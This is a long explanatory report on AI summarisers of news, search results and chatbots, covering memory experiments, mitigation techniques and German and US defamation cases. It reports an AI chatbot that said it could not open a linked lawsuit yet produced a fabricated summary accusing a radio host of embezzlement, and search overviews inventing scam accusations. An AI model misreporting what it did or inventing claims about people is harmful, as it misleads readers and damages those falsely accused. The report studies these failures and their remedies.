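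These summaries are terrible, but they are weak evidence about phone alerts or search overviews. Describing a video is a different task from shortening a text, and 20 summaries of two nearly identical clips are a tiny sample. The prompt also required at least 300 words about 25 seconds of mostly uneventful video, which encourages padding.

The memory experiment is stronger. American adults watched one of the clips online and read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. The researchers had edited ChatGPT's text so that one version named the right sign and the other named the wrong one. They told some readers that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Everyone then answered 12 two-option questions about the clip. Of the 360 people who started, 331 finished and 328 passed the attention checks, according to Khusainov (2026) in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать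 воспоминания о событиях*, a Russian account of the study.

| Summary | Readers who chose the right sign |
|---|---|
| Named the right sign | 83.6% |
| Named the wrong sign | 44.8% |
| Named the wrong sign, labelled as AI-written | 46.3% |
| Named the wrong sign, labelled as human-written | 43.4% |

People hadn't forgotten the clip as a whole, since they answered 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly.

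Every participant read a summary, so the gap of 39 points combines the help from a right summary with the harm from a wrong one. A crude model can separate them. Suppose that a share m of people remember the sign firmly enough to ignore the summary, and that each of the others follows the summary with probability q. Then

m + (1 − m) × q = 0.836

m + (1 − m) × (1 − q) = 0.448

Adding the two equations gives 1 + m = 1.284, so m is about 28% and q is about 77%. With no summary, the other 72% would have guessed, and about 64% of all answers would have been right. On these assumptions, the wrong summary lowered the share of right answers by about 19 points. The true drop could be quite different, because a wrong summary may be less persuasive than a right one.

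The model also suggests that many people never noticed the sign. Someone who didn't notice it and answers from the summary is using the best information available rather than misremembering the crash. The test can't distinguish this from a changed memory, though the person may end up with a false belief either way.

### From eyewitnesses to news readers

People who read a false news alert, such as "Netanyahu arrested", usually have no memory of the event to check it against. People who read the summary of the crash had seen the crash for themselves, whereas a false alert only has to fit with what readers already know. A plausible error in an alert could therefore be even easier to believe than the wrong road sign.

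The effect could also be weaker outside the study, because other coverage often contradicts a false headline within hours, and people glance at an alert instead of reading 300 words before a test. SmarterArticles describes the 1978 experiments that the new study is based on. Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed 1,242 people slides of a similar accident, and misleading information impaired memory more when it came just before the memory test than when it came right after the slides. Sim, Eiger and Kohno gave their test straight after the summary, so their result may overstate what people would still believe a week later.

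Two other experiments are closer to news because people knew about the events only from text. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired people's memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

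In the other experiment, which PsyPost describes, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read an article and then gave them an honest or misleading AI summary or chat. People given the misleading versions also remembered less of the true information and were less confident in what they did recall, according to Deccan Herald. But the researchers were studying malicious chatbots, which may mislead more effectively than a product that makes mistakes by accident.

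In both experiments, people had read an accurate text first. Someone who sees only an alert or overview hasn't, so the results don't apply directly. An experiment to fill this gap would be easy to run. One group would read a false alert and another the original headline, and a few days later both would report what they thought had happened. Giving half of each group the full article in between would show how well later reading corrects the error.

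### Effects on opinions and choices

A summary can change what people think without containing a false claim. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that 84% of people in an experiment would buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews, compared with 52% after reading the original reviews. One explanation the researchers offer is that models give more weight to the beginning of a text. If reviewers praise a product first and complain later, the summary may leave out the complaints.

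People may also underestimate how much a summary affects them. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of where AI summaries appear on a page, participants ranked the summaries below user reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. But the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it as such, and it often swayed people who had marked it as unhelpful.

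This could help explain an odd result in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Overviews changed what people clicked on, but people without them were just as satisfied with their searches, and over 95% of each group either noticed no change to their results or weren't sure whether they had changed. People may rely on overviews without giving them much thought.

Neither the shopping experiment nor *First Impressions* was about news or politics. People are often undecided about a product they have never heard of, so a summary can influence them a lot. They are likely to have firmer views about a politician, and a single overview should change those views less.

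### Do labels and warnings help?

In the crash experiment, readers of the wrong summary did only about 3 points better when it was labelled as written by an AI than when it was labelled as written by a person. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) concludes that knowing about the AI "offered zero cognitive defense", which is too strong. If each group had about 80 people, the result is compatible with anything from a 12-point loss to an 18-point gain. That range does rule out full protection, which would have required a gain of nearly 40 points.

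It isn't surprising that the label did so little, since it identified who wrote the text but didn't show people that the sign was wrong or give them a way to find out. *First Impressions* makes a related objection to disclosures that aim to reduce trust in AI. Its participants were already sceptical of the summaries but were still influenced by them.

Giving readers something to do seems to work better. Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards: having people actively monitor the AI-generated report for errors, and having them watch body-camera footage of the incident. Both were "largely effective", though the team calls the protection "partial" in its conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Police officers may have the time and the duty to review a report this way, but someone glancing at a lock screen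 has neither, and often has no second source to hand.

The BBC and Ipsos tested the most explicit warning, a note saying that journalists had checked the summary and found errors of a particular kind. Everyone in their survey saw a real AI news summary containing an error, and half also saw the note. After people learned about the errors, instinctive disagreement with the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" rose by 11 points.

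That is a modest shift for such a blunt warning. In the same survey, 84% predicted that a factual mistake would greatly affect their trust in a summary, so people seem to expect to react more strongly than they do. The comparison is rough, because only some of the summaries contained factual errors and trusting one summary isn't the same as trusting AI in general. No vendor could use this warning, because a vendor that knew about a particular error would correct it. Apple's set-up warning is much vaguer.

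### Whom readers blame

The BBC and Ipsos survey also asked who is responsible when an AI summary of the news is wrong. The answer depends heavily on the question:

| Question | AI side | Government or regulators | News providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should ensure that AI answers are accurate? | 36% | 31% | 23% |
| Who is to blame for an error? | 20% the technology, 18% its provider | – | 13% |
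| Should the news source be held responsible for errors? | – | – | 35% |

The share of people who hold the news provider responsible is 13%, 23% or 35%, depending on the measure. The highest figure comes from instinctive agreement with a single statement, which doesn't make people choose between the news provider and the AI side. The 13% is the best guide to where people put the blame for an error, and by that measure the AI side gets about three times as much blame. The BBC's conclusion that audiences "blame news providers as well as AI developers" is true of a minority. The BBC has an interest in this result, as it does in the EBU study's.

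Even 13% is a lot for a mistake the news provider didn't make. Ipsos ran six workshops with 36 people to find out why readers react as they do. Participants tended to blame the AI for a technical slip such as a wrong date, but shifted towards blaming the named source when the error changed the meaning of the story. Some thought a publisher should protect its name wherever it appears. One woman suggested that journalists review whatever the AI produces, which "only takes a couple of minutes". That might be true of one summary, but publishers can't review the millions of summaries they never see.

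No newer survey seems to have repeated the question about blame, so opinion may have changed since May 2025. The survey also dealt with assistants, which people choose to open. An alert arrives under the publisher's icon, and in December 2024 only a small symbol indicated that Apple's software had rewritten it. Someone who believed the false headline about Rafael Nadal and later learned the truth could easily have concluded that the BBC had made it up. A clear label might do more good here than in the crash experiment, because it can show readers who made an error even if it doesn't stop them from believing it.

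## Ways to reduce the errors

Readers rarely open the source, and a label does little to protect them from a false summary, so preventing errors is mostly up to vendors.

### Deciding not to summarize

The simplest remedy is to show no summary. Phone users lose very little, because they still have the original alert. Search users still have the ordinary results, and the people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment who lost their overviews were just as satisfied with their searches. Chatbot users lose more, because a refusal may leave them with nothing. The EBU toolkit lists refusing a legitimate news question as a fault in itself.

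A vendor can exclude whole categories of content from its summaries, as Apple did with news in January 2025. Google's 2024 blog post *AI Overviews* stated a similar aim for "hard news topics, where freshness and factuality are important". But ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes an Australian study of more than 17,000 search results from April to June 2025, in which nearly half of the political and news searches produced an overview. The study shows that Google's rule excluded much less than a reader of the blog post might expect. It doesn't prove that Google broke the rule, because many of those searches were about long-running issues, which may not count as hard news.

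In that study, Google most often declined to summarize results for political figures and sensitive topics. Users saw only a message that an overview was "not available for this search", so they couldn't tell whether good sources were scarce, the software had failed or Google had chosen to avoid the subject.

A vendor can also check, for each question, whether the retrieved pages contain enough to answer it. Just telling the model to decline when they don't works badly. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) gave 12 open models 300 questions with enough evidence and 300 without, and told them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions that lacked evidence, and some also refused many of the answerable ones (up to 29.7%). Missing evidence is easy to overlook because the pages look relevant.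 If someone asks when the director of *Parasite* was born, one page may name the director and another may list the film's awards, but neither gives a birth date.

Chen and colleagues built a separate program, RINSE, that scores the evidence before the model writes anything. It adds up three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient when taken together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, RINSE ranked the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model and 50% for guessing. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, which is fast enough for a search engine, but it might not be accurate enough, since it was right only 68.4% of the time on its hardest dataset.

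The gain from withholding answers seems modest. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reduced hallucinations by 2–10% on the questions its models still answered. It also found many cases where a model answered correctly from insufficient pages, and withholding would lose those answers. Both papers tested question answering rather than summarization.

If the sources conflict, a vendor can have the summary report the disagreement, which is better than giving no answer. For example, "Sources give 1986 or 1987" would have been a good answer about the Bob Marley Museum.

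### Giving the model the right text

A model also needs the full text, its date and its publisher. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot accurately repeated the figure of 30 members from a 2023 CBC story, but NATO had 32 members by the time CBC asked. Including the story's date in the prompt would have signaled that the figure might be out of date. Including the publisher's name would help summaries credit the right source, especially if the software copied the name from the page's data instead of leaving the model to write it.

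Nobody seems to have measured how much adding a date and a name helps, but it would take little time. At the reading speed Apple reported in 2024, a phone would read the 15 extra tokens in about 9 milliseconds. A 1,000-token article would take 0.6 seconds, and the phone would have to download it first.

Giving an AI summarizer more text doesn't always help, though. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* includes a hand check of 880 summary sentences, of which 144 contained something the article didn't confirm. In 19 of those, the detail came from elsewhere on the web page, such as the title of an embedded video. Software that separates the article from the rest of the page should prevent most such errors.

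### Training for faithfulness

Developers can train a model to stay close to its source. Google says it does this for AI Mode by rewarding statements that are likely to be accurate and "backed up by inputs".

The second half of that reward matters because a correct answer can also come from memory. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that rewarding only the final answer made small models' reasoning less faithful, even when the answer was right, so its method scores the individual steps. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) also penalizes unsupported steps and gives credit for valid partial reasoning. Models trained this way hallucinated less, and their answers were at least as accurate as before. These results are for reasoning tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries.

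*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the exact stretches of text that are wrong to train summarization models. This makes sense because labeling a mostly good summary "bad" over one false name would penalize the good parts too.

Training adds no delay when someone uses the product, which makes it attractive for phones. But developers have to repeat it for every new model, and Chen and colleagues point out that later training for other goals can erode its effects.

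### Favouring words from the source

A vendor can also change how a finished model picks its words. Context-Fidelity Boosting, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, raises the probability of words that appear in the source. A model gives every possible next word a raw score before turning the scores into probabilities. The method adds a boost Δ to some of them:

new score(w) = old score(w) + Δ, if w appears in the source

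new score(w) = old score(w), otherwise

Adding Δ to a word's score multiplies its probability by e^Δ, and the software then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. In the earlier example about peace talks, the model gave Geneva 53%, Genoa 39% and everything else 8%. If only Genoa appears in the source, adding 1 to its score multiplies its probability by 2.72. After rescaling, Genoa, the correct city, is the most likely word at 63%, and Geneva falls to 32%.

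The simplest version uses the same boost everywhere. Another adjusts it to how much the source changes the model's predictions:

Δ = δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) × D

Here D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which was about 0.36 in the peace talks example. A third version also gives larger boosts to the source words that seem most relevant at that point in the summary, based on the model's attention and on similarity of meaning.

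Three annotators rated the third version 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.82 and 4.03 for two rival methods, and its writing was about as fluent as theirs. By the paper's estimate, the method adds less than 0.01% to the computing the model uses per word. But the summarization tables don't compare the method with ordinary word choice, only with rivals, so they don't show how much a vendor would gain by switching it on. The models tested were also small and old (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral).

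Context-Fidelity Boosting did poorly when the source contradicted the model's memory, as in the Genoa example. On such questions, Llama 3 gave the source's answer 35% of the time with this method and 86.5% of the time with a competing method that suppresses memory.

It also can do little to prevent errors made entirely of source words. "Morning ferries to stop from Monday" uses only words from the ferry story, so they would all get a boost. Such errors are common. In the hand check of browser summaries, 51 of the 163 inaccurate sentences had attribution errors, often because the summary had merged two people's statements. Only 9 contained an entirely made-up claim.

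### Limiting the length

Shorter summaries leave less room for mistakes, but also for words like "alleged". *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) tested a 50-word limit on 100 Arabic texts in June 2026. Six models wrote summaries without a limit: Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and two Arabic-focused models, ALLaM and Jais. All except Jais also wrote them with the limit. Five models then judged whether each summary was accurate.

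The paper reports that the limit cut the share of inaccurate summaries from 7.20% to 5.04%, or by about 30%. For the five models tested both ways, the fall was from 7.28% to 5.04%. Here are the results for those five, by judge:

| Judge | Rated inaccurate, no limit | Rated inaccurate, 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| ALLaM | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 1.0% |
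| Jais | 17.8% | 18.2% |

The whole improvement comes from Llama's scores, since the other four judges' average was 5.75% with and without the limit. Llama may have detected something the others missed, or it may just score long summaries more harshly. Even a real fall in errors wouldn't show that each claim had become more reliable, because shorter summaries contain fewer claims.

In the browser study, longer summaries had a higher share of supported sentences, after accounting for browser, topic and article length. This study wasn't an experiment either, but together the two give vendors little reason to expect that a length limit alone will make summaries more faithful.

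### Checking the finished summary

After the model writes a summary, a checker can test each claim against the source and remove those that fail. Suppose 110 of a product's 1,000 claims are unsupported, the rate that Xu and colleagues found in Google's overviews. A checker that catches 80% of the unsupported claims removes 88 and leaves 22. If it also wrongly removes 5% of the 890 supported claims, or about 45, then about 868 claims remain, and 2.5% of them are unsupported.

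A stricter checker removes more of both:

| Checker | Bad claims left | Good claims lost | Share of remaining claims unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 0 | 11.0% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly rejects 1% | 44 | 9 | 4.8% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly rejects 5% | 22 | 45 | 2.5% |
| Catches 91%, wrongly rejects 24% | 10 | 213 | 1.5% |

The figures in the middle two rows are invented. The last row uses the error rates of HallOumi, the checker in the Northwestern health audit, on a sample of 100 statements. A checker with those rates would discard nearly a quarter of the good claims.

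Even a checker that removes only 5% of good claims would have about a 45% chance of removing at least one from an overview with 13 claims, if its mistakes were independent. The lost claim might be that morning ferries will run as normal, or that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, and removing it would make a faithful summary misleading.

As the summaries improve, checking also removes more good claims for each bad one. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the 80% checker would remove 16 bad claims and 49 good ones.

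Rewriting rejected claims instead of dropping them could save some of the good ones. The model could use the explanations from Si and colleagues' FaithLens to see what to fix, but the product would need to generate the sentence again and check the new version. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) uses faithfulness scores to choose which sentences go into a summary of limited length. This avoids rewriting if the available sentences cover the main points.

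Google may already check some overviews after generating them. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) ran 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy and found that some result pages had an overview in their code that users couldn't see. Google apparently generated these overviews and then withheld them, but it isn't clear from the hidden text whether the reason was an unsupported claim, a sensitive topic or something else.

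### Quotations, links and report buttons

A product can avoid rewriting altogether if the model only selects a passage and ordinary software copies it word for word as a quotation. Software can also search the source for any quotation the model has written and, if there is no exact match, remove the quotation marks or the whole sentence. This check would have caught Perplexity's version of Sharon Graham's complaint about pay cuts. It needs little computation and is almost perfectly reliable, which is rare, but it doesn't detect quotations that are misleading out of context. Quotations also take up more space than a good paraphrase.

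Links beside each claim make checking easier, but they help only the few readers who click. In the Australian study, overviews about political issues were the longest and most detailed, yet they often lacked prominent links beside the text. The study suggests showing how many sources each citation icon represents. That number could mislead readers if several of the sources copied the same agency report.

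A report button helps only if the reader notices the error. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that people can send feedback on any overview, and that the company uses feedback and human reviewers to improve quality. This should work for absurd answers that many people see, but it will miss most plausible errors, because someone who believes a false date has no reason to report it. A useful report about a summary of private messages might also require the reader to send the vendor a friend's words.

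### What vendors state and what outsiders have tested

Google has described its safeguards in some detail, and outsiders have tested several of them. Outsiders have produced much less evidence on the other vendors' safeguards.

| Vendor's statement | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| Google: overviews show only information that good web results support | Cited pages didn't support 11.0% of claims, according to Xu and colleagues |
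| Google: health and money searches get a higher standard | In the Northwestern audit, high-risk health questions got overviews without sources more often than low-risk ones |
| Google: training for AI Mode rewards supported statements | No test has isolated the effect |
| Apple: other models screened its training summaries for unsupported claims | AI Forensics found many unsupported claims about ambiguous texts, but may not have tested the version that summarizes notifications |
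| Microsoft: Copilot's email summaries link to the messages used | No published error rate for these summaries |
| OpenAI: its researchers propose penalizing wrong answers more than "I don't know" | No test of whether this makes summaries more faithful |

The OpenAI proposal offers advice about tests and doesn't describe how ChatGPT works. The products in the table might do worse without their safeguards, so their failures don't prove that the safeguards are useless. Measuring a safeguard's effect would require running the same product with and without it, which normally only the vendor can do.

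### Why products may leave remedies out

Cost is one obstacle. If overviews were as common and as long across all Google searches as in the Washington University sample, there would be about 8.9 trillion claims a year to check. At the prices that Si and colleagues report, checking them would cost roughly $740 million a year with FaithLens and $114 billion with GPT-5.2. Google could pay much less by using its own chips and reusing answers to repeated searches, but only a small checker looks affordable at this scale.

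Checking also takes time. FaithLens writes out its reasoning and an explanation before its verdict, so a product that waits for the verdict will feel slower. If the product shows the summary first, sentences that fail the check may disappear while people are reading them.

Phones have tighter limits on memory and power. FaithLens would need about 3.7 GB of memory even if it were compressed as tightly as Apple's 2024 summarizer, and running it on every alert would drain the battery. A phone could still apply simple rules, such as showing the original alert if the summary adds a name or number, or drops "not", "alleged" or "warrant". Such rules would miss many errors and reject some good paraphrases, but a false alarm would only mean showing the original text.

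Several remedies also make summaries longer, which undermines the brevity that makes them useful. A lock screen has little room for a qualifier, a quotation and a link.

Vendors can probably do better within these limits, because products that do the same job already differ widely. When three browsers summarized the same news articles in early 2026, the articles supported 88.3% of the sentences from Microsoft Edge, 83.4% from Perplexity's Comet and 76.6% from Google Chrome. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for summary length. They could come from the models, the instructions or the text each browser passes to its model, but only the vendors can check which.

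## The vendor's legal liability for false summaries

When a search overview wrongly calls a company a scam, it isn't obvious who published the false claim. The vendor can argue that it only displays other people's pages in a shorter form, so the company should complain to whoever wrote them. The company can reply that none of those people wrote the sentence. Two German courts disagreed on this within four days in 2026, and the main American rulings so far have rested on other grounds.

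Most of the cases use defamation law or the German right of personality, which protects the reputation of companies as well as people.

### The older protection for search engines

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled in 2018 that a search engine doesn't have to check pages before it lists them. It has to act only after someone points out a specific violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages and can't investigate their claims. It also thought that a general duty to check would endanger search engines, which people need to make sensible use of the internet.

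German law treats an ordinary search engine as an "indirect interferer", someone who helps spread another person's harmful statement. A "direct interferer" makes the statement or adopts it. A court can order either to stop without finding fault, but an indirect interferer must be warned first. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google is responsible in principle for the search terms its autocomplete suggests, because its own program produces them. However, Google had to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

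American law protects search engines more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Courts have applied it even when the service left the material up after a complaint. But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information counts as its provider, and Section 230 does not protect providers from liability for their own words.

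In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google even though its search result was misleading, because Google had only shortened someone else's text automatically. The result for Colin O'Kroley's name showed the phrase "indecency with a child", then an ellipsis, then the title of his lawsuit. The phrase came from the previous case in a list of court decisions and had nothing to do with him.

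An AI summary usually contains new sentences, which makes a Section 230 defence harder to use. American courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to whatever makes the content unlawful. Under that test, a vendor might keep the protection for a faithful paraphrase of a defamatory page, because the accusation came from the page, but probably not for an accusation that the model added. The Supreme Court hasn't decided the question, though Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that Section 230 might not cover AI-generated content.

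### The Munich ruling

The most detailed judgment on a false overview is LG München I (2026), from a regional court in Munich. The claimants were a publishing house with 12 imprints, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines as GeraMond. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the shop's name and *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested.

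The overview began, in PPC Land's translation, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It misspelled GeraMond and linked the publishers to two unrelated firms. It also accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions, demanding money from people who had already paid, and changing names to avoid being traced. It then listed signs of the supposed scam and gave advice, starting with not paying unjustified demands. A second search six days later produced a similar answer that added a claim about unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

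Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned readers about a different business and didn't mention the publishers. Google's system seems to have treated the two businesses as one, and the overview stated that one was another name for the other. This is the kind of error described earlier, in which a name gets attached to someone else's actions, but here the mix-up was between companies.

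The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used the online form it pointed them to. A search on 10 February still returned similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. By the time the overviews changed, the publishers had gone to court. Some of the later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

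#### The court's reasons

On 28 May the court granted an interim injunction and ruled that Google was a direct interferer. It gave three main reasons.

The overview used its own words and structure. Unlike a list of search results, it began with "Yes" and ended with advice on dealing with debt collectors. The court attributed the text to Google because Google had chosen to offer the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

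The court gave the most weight to claims that appeared in none of the linked pages: that the publishers were connected with the two firms and that they had changed names. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that no connection existed, and Google offered no specific evidence against it.

The court's other reason was that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue. They couldn't sue the law firm, because its article was about someone else. And if Google had to remove only obvious violations, it could ignore any falsehood that took some investigation to recognize.

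LG München I found that the reasons behind the 2018 ruling didn't apply. Google can't easily investigate what a stranger has written about a company, but it can compare its own summary with the underlying pages. The court also reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet but can manage without overviews.

That comparison would have caught the central error in this case. But under the ruling, a vendor could also lose such a case over a faithful summary of a false review. Google had pointed to customer reviews and forum posts that complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service, so some of the overview's claims may have been based on real pages. The court answered that anonymous reviews don't prove that a complaint is true. Google had turned the complaints into statements of its own, and because these damaged the publishers' reputation, it had to show that they were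 true, which it couldn't do. Writing "some reviewers complain that" might help, but the court didn't decide whether it would.

Google couldn't rely much on free speech either. The court classified the sentence about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unreasonable. But this opinion was based on the false connection with the other firms. It also came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's conviction, so the court treated it mainly as part of Google's business.

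#### Whether users should check

Google argued that sensible users can follow the links and know not to trust AI text blindly. The court accepted that users can check, but ruled that this doesn't excuse the statement. It relied on German press law, under which a newspaper can be liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview also made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to read every linked page anyway.

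This reasoning fits the evidence that readers rarely open the sources. The comparison with newspapers is imperfect, though, because a newspaper writes both the headline and the article, while Google places its text beside links to other people's work, which gives readers some sign that the text is a digest. That sign would have helped very little in this case, because a reader who opened the law firm's article would have found a real warning about a real business and might well have assumed it was the one in Google's text.

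#### What the publishers lost and what remains open

Two of the publishers' requests failed, including one over the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court thought this claim wasn't damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and they hadn't.

The other concerned the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and carried out debt collection. The court found that neither overview contained this claim and that readers could at most have inferred it. This is puzzling, because the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends by describing a known scam that does both. Grammatically, that sentence is about the scam and not the publisher, which may be what the court had in mind, but few readers would notice the difference.

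Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition and has to pay 80% of the court fees. Changes to the overviews didn't protect Google from the ruling, because the system could generate the old claims again and Google hadn't signed a binding promise to prevent this. The court awarded no damages.

The court left open whether a vendor's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint, because Google had already received one. The question matters because the argument about a gap in protection applies only to a rule limited to obvious violations. If vendors had to compare the summary with its sources after every specific complaint, most of the gap would close. Victims would still have no remedy for the harm done before they complained, but an injunction doesn't repair that harm either.

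A Google spokesperson called the errors "specific and narrow" and said the company planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No decision on an appeal appears to have been published since.

### Other German courts

In an earlier case, a group of doctors challenged Google's overview of penis enlargement surgery under competition law. According to the overview, the hidden part of the penis "is severed and moved to the outside". Surgeons actually cut the ligaments that hold it in place. On 10 September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected the doctors' application, because the next bullet points explained the procedure correctly and readers would understand it from the text as a whole.

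The court did consider it possible for an objectively false overview to unlawfully obstruct a business, given Google's dominance in search. Accounts differ on whether the court treated the text as Google's own. heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that it left the question open. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that it rejected Google's description of overviews as merely third-party information. The passages PPC Land quotes suggest that the court leaned against Google on this question but didn't need a firm answer, since the doctors lost anyway.

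The Frankfurt and Munich rulings are easy to reconcile if we compare what readers could see. The Frankfurt overview corrected its mistake a few lines further down, whereas readers of the Munich overview had to leave it to find the mistake. A checker that scored the Frankfurt overview claim by claim would probably have flagged the sentence about severing, but the court judged the overall impression.

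The Berlin ruling is harder to reconcile with the Munich ruling, which came four days earlier. On 1 June 2026, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's complaint about AI overviews that listed cheap imitations of its scents. It held that overviews are just a new format for search results and that Google doesn't adopt their content as its own. In the court's view, an ordinary user understands that the software summarizes other people's pages, even if the overview doesn't explicitly refer to those pages.

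The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* calls this the opposite conclusion. The two courts did differ on whose content an overview is, but they applied different legal tests. The perfume company sued under trademark law, not over an invented fact, so it had to show that Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, reads the Munich decision as attributing the text to Google at least where the AI adds content, recommendations or errors that aren't in the search results. On that reading, a court could find Google responsible for the false scam warning but not for an accurate list of perfumes.

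The Berlin court reasoned, on weak factual grounds, that the content of an answer depends only on which third-party information fits the query. Models also draw on what they learned in training and sometimes merge unrelated sources. In the Washington University audit, the cited pages did not support 11% of claims. The publishers' problem in Munich arose because the output contained something that no third party had published.

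Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability. Besides the Munich and Frankfurt cases, he lists a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm appeal court decision under unfair-competition law. He doesn't discuss the Berlin case, which doesn't fit that pattern. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the disagreement, though under a different statute.

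### Three American lawsuits

An American defamation claim generally requires a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, publication, fault and usually some harm. Publication means only that somebody other than the plaintiff received the statement. To establish fault, a private person normally has to show negligence, or a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which means that the defendant published the statement knowing it was false or seriously doubting it.

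These rules assume a speaker who can know whether a statement is false. When a model writes a sentence, nobody at the company has read it, so it is hard to show that the company knew it was false. This becomes easier to show after a specific complaint. For public figures, the American fault rule may therefore work much like the old German rule, with liability starting only after notice.

#### Walters v. OpenAI

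In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit over gun rights. It did this properly when he pasted in parts of the complaint. When he gave it a link instead, it told him it couldn't open the document but produced a summary anyway. According to this summary, the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters.

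A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that Riehl couldn't reasonably have taken ChatGPT's output as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings that it could be wrong and he had the real complaint, and he soon established that the output was false. The court also found neither negligence nor actual malice. It rejected the argument that releasing a system known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, since that would impose liability without fault. Walters had suffered no actual loss and hadn't asked for a correction. OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230, so the case doesn't settle whether that law protects chatbots.

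#### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in 2025 because search overviews stated that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses. According to Wolf River, the pages linked in the overviews didn't contain the accusation against it, and customers who saw the claim cancelled their contracts.

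If the company can prove its account, its case is stronger than Walters's. The readers were potential customers who believed the claim, so publication and harm are much easier to show. The company will also argue that, as a private business, it has to prove only negligence. No court had ruled on the merits by late 2025.

#### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025. He alleges that its chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution. On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar claims by its chatbot but dropped that case.

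At this stage, the court takes the allegations as true and asks whether they could support a claim, so a ruling doesn't mean that Starbuck is right. Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents and put off the new questions about AI.

To show fault, Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams called the theory "sensational" but wouldn't rule out, before any evidence had been exchanged, that the tool could examine its own programming. But a chatbot's statements about its own design are very weak evidence, because the model generates them the same way it generates everything else and could have made them up too. Internal records and tests of the model would be far more informative.

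#### Distortion and invention

The cases involve quite different errors:

| Case | False claim | Kind of error | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers v. Google | They run subscription scams | Distorted source: a warning about another firm | Injunction, May 2026; Google announced an appeal |
| Frankfurt doctors v. Google | Surgeons sever part of the penis | Misleading wording, corrected further down | Application rejected, September 2025 |
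| Wolf River v. Google | The attorney general is suing it | Distorted sources, according to the company | No ruling on the merits by late 2025 |
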